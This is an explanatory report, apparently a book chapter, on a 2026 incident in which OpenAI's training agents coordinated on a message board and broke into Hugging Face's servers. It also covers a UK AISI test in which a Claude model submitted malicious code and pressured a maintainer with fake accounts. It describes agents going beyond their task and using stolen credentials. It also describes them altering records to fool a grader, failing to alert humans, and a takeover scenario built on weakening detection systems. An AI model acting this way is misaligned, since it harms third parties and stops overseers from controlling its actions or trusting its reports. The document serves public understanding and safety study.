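*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side.

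### From shared notes to a break-in

The trouble began two months earlier, in May. According to OpenAI, some agents in training received tasks they couldn't complete because they lacked access to the files they needed. One left a note on an internal server that supplied software to all the agents, asking any agent that found the file it was missing to upload it. Others came across such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

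In late June, agents in a hacking test took control of that server. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but the people on call said the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the server down. OpenAI replaced the server, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and switched off their usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

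Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't give anyone access. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task starts a new message board; within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
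| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July, early morning | The same agent gets Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal files, and hundreds of agents join in |
| 11 July, afternoon | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once, including the most important coordinators |
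| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Nobody has explained why so many stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control probably shut them down.

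A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this behaviour in May, June and early July, but the agents still got through. The ten-step calculation doesn't allow for agents getting through after staff have noticed them. Noticing helps only if someone understands what they have seen and is willing to stop the work.

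### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. They began looking for ways to fool this grader, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

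Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around a grader that didn't exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI checked only the answers, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting them.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
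| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or computers for the group | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They judge that the grader was the main reason for about 60 of the agents and finding solutions for about 30. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions, as does Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. These descriptions differ less from the investigators' account than they seem to, since on these figures at least 86 of the 100 agents had both reasons.

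The difference still matters for prevention. If agents only try to get the answers, a company can hide the answers better. Agents that already have the answers and then tamper with the grading are harder to deal with. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it.

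### How the group worked

The agent that started the message board could do only a limited amount of work before its run ended. On 9 July it handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and could do much more work. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

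The agents were less tightly organized than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss that Axios describes in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. While the coordinator was active, about 90 percent of assignments came from other agents, and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Removing the coordinator alone probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, but removing all the leading agents might have, since activity fell sharply after they stopped running on 12 July.

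The coordinator appointed the recruiters mentioned earlier, which looked for volunteers for experiments that could crash an agent or ruin its own task. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. After another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds, it seems to have gone ahead. In an early experiment, a volunteer tried to force its own machine to restart and never came back. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

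Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, but many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer, so they had little left to lose. One agent proposed an experiment that could help only the others, and several of them tried it. The agent that proposed it removed its own version minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its task was too high.

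The agents also interfered with one another's work. They developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, and these sometimes worked well. One agent waited for an absent colleague, announced a countdown before replacing a missing file, and was thanked afterwards. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to wait, and at least one complained that somebody had overwritten its work.

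On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. They also say it's hard to know how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Within five days, the agents had a rough version of rules that human organisations took a long time to develop, though the agents had presumably learned a good deal from human examples in training.

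### Who joined and who refused

Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged that it was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

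The investigators found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and declined to take part. They didn't try to count every refusal, so there may have been others. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job, and others wrote that they had no way to do it, although they hadn't looked for one.

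This silence is striking, but by itself it's weaker evidence of loyalty than it may seem. Suppose each member of a human group has a 5 percent chance per year of exposing it, the rate used earlier for secret groups. The chance that 1,200 such people stay silent for five days is

$$0.95^{1200 \times 5/365} \approx 0.43$$

so silence would be quite likely even in a group with that many potential informers. What's more surprising is how quickly the agents joined. The earlier rate was for people who had chosen a cause and accepted its risks, whereas most of these agents had known about the group for three days at most.

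Pressure from other agents could also restrain them. One agent found access to an email account and asked the group whether it could email a researcher for permission to see a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. For ethical reasons, a different agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. Such limits were rare, and they mostly changed how agents took part rather than stopping them from taking part.

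### What they failed to do

As of 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the grader it expected. It built easier versions of some of the programs that agents had to attack, but the investigators never saw the group get the test to use them. The coordinator hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to those programs, and seems to have lost interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no sign of a connection.

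Agents made some records show one action while they carried out another. The investigators found such changes in at least 96 of the records they studied, about 7 percent. These were small, obvious tests, but more careful tampering would be hard to detect. The agents wrote about fooling the automatic grader and hardly ever about fooling people. The investigators found no case in which an agent succeeded in rewriting the record of something it had already done.

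The group failed to do what the investigators say most of its agents were trying to do. The agents did download private files from a related test, so OpenAI's statement that the group successfully completed its objectives is true only if the objective was to obtain test material.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that most of the roughly 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed. But failed attempts do little to set agents back, so the entry-point calculation fits them well.

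### The damage and its costs

OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. According to the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests.

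The published figures are not enough to tell whether the direct harm to Hugging Face was outsized. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside specialists and report the attack to the police, but its disclosure does not include the cost. Even if the total came to $5 million, that would be only about $7,000 per agent, whereas two teenagers cost Transport for London £29 million. Computing power would be a better measure of the group's size than the number of agents, but OpenAI withheld how much they used.

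Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A group that wanted to destroy things could probably have done much more damage with the same access, so the attack is better evidence of how far a group of agents can get into a company's systems than of how much harm it would do there.

The harm to OpenAI was probably greater. It rebuilt much of its research infrastructure and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its other training. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The attack on Hugging Face didn't directly cause that pause, though it surely made OpenAI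 more cautious.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

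Schneier, who writes about computer security, asked why prosecutors hadn't charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet and led to its author's conviction. The comparison is imperfect because Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

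Most of the harm to OpenAI was induced harm, but that doesn't mean OpenAI overreacted. Until it understood what had happened, it had good reason to fear that its agents would do the same again.

### Limits of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI's offices to study records that were often millions of words long. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't question the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

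The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators found no sign that the copies had lied, but can't rule it out.

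METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The evidence for the main events is stronger than the evidence for the agents' motives, because Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used and matched them with its own logs.

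### How close this came to a takeover

Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that AI agents were doing six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. In the attack, hundreds of agents worked together on long projects that continued after individual agents stopped running.

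In the scenario she describes, agents keep a hidden group running on an AI company's computers, weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer, more capable models. The company hands more and more of its work to AI systems, and governments come to depend on the same systems, until the agents can seize power. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, but she isn't forecasting a takeover in that time.

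Part of this has already happened on a small scale. On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the internal server. They didn't need to have met the earlier agents or share a long-term plan with them.

But "more than halfway" is hard to assess because it depends on how difficult the remaining steps are. As with the five-stage weapons project described earlier, the chance of completing all the remaining steps could be a few percent or more than half, depending on the odds at each one. The attack on Hugging Face shows something about how agents cooperate, but very little about whether they could stay hidden for months from people looking for them.

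People usually reply that the agents were only trying very hard to finish a task. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that happened only because the tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a long time and messages from other agents led them astray. Its review of training supports this. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and they did both more often as training went on. OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and tools it uses in public products can cut its tendency to attack other systems during the test more than a hundredfold.

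This is probably right about the motive, but it's less reassuring than it sounds. Agents that cared only about a test score still broke into another company, and plenty of useful work involves difficult tasks and long hours. Cotra's argument also doesn't depend on agents hating people or wanting power for its own sake. She told Axios that companies can't rely on stronger test environments alone, because agents with the same motives will soon be better at getting out. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about that.

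In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport objects to how people talk about the attack. He describes an agent as a simple program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. He originally described a "swarm" as a way of dividing one long job into smaller requests so that the model doesn't lose track. On 1 September he added a correction, saying that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent programs, which had found one another without a central program to manage them. He also noted that the model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate, which made the messages somewhat less surprising.

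The correction undercuts his first argument, but not his other two. He points out that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and that models trained on science fiction may write like characters in it. Those are good reasons to be careful with the agents' talk of sacrifice and excitement, but they give little reason to doubt the attack itself. Investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them, and Hugging Face matched the logs it recovered from the agents with its own.

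One of Newport's readers adds in the comments that saying the agents "believed" in a strict grader helps to predict what they did, since most of their projects would have been pointless without one. We can describe them this way without deciding whether they really have beliefs.

Newport concludes that OpenAI built a dangerous system and should be held responsible for it. He wants companies to stop running such experiments and regulators to hold them strictly liable for the damage. Cotra also wants enforceable rules for AI companies. They disagree much more about where the technology is heading than about whether OpenAI should have been more careful.

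### A single model in Britain

A single AI model can attack a stranger without help from other agents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access turned on and safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

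The model in the British test tried to manipulate a person, and it invented allies because it had none. In that respect, its behavior was worse than what the investigators saw at Hugging Face, where an agent vetoed a single polite email to a researcher. AI personas could similarly create fake majorities online on a larger scale, although a whole community is a much harder target than one maintainer.

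The institute later replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The agents at Hugging Face showed much the same gap between what they wrote about ethics and what they did. Group pressure therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of this gap, though it may widen it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.
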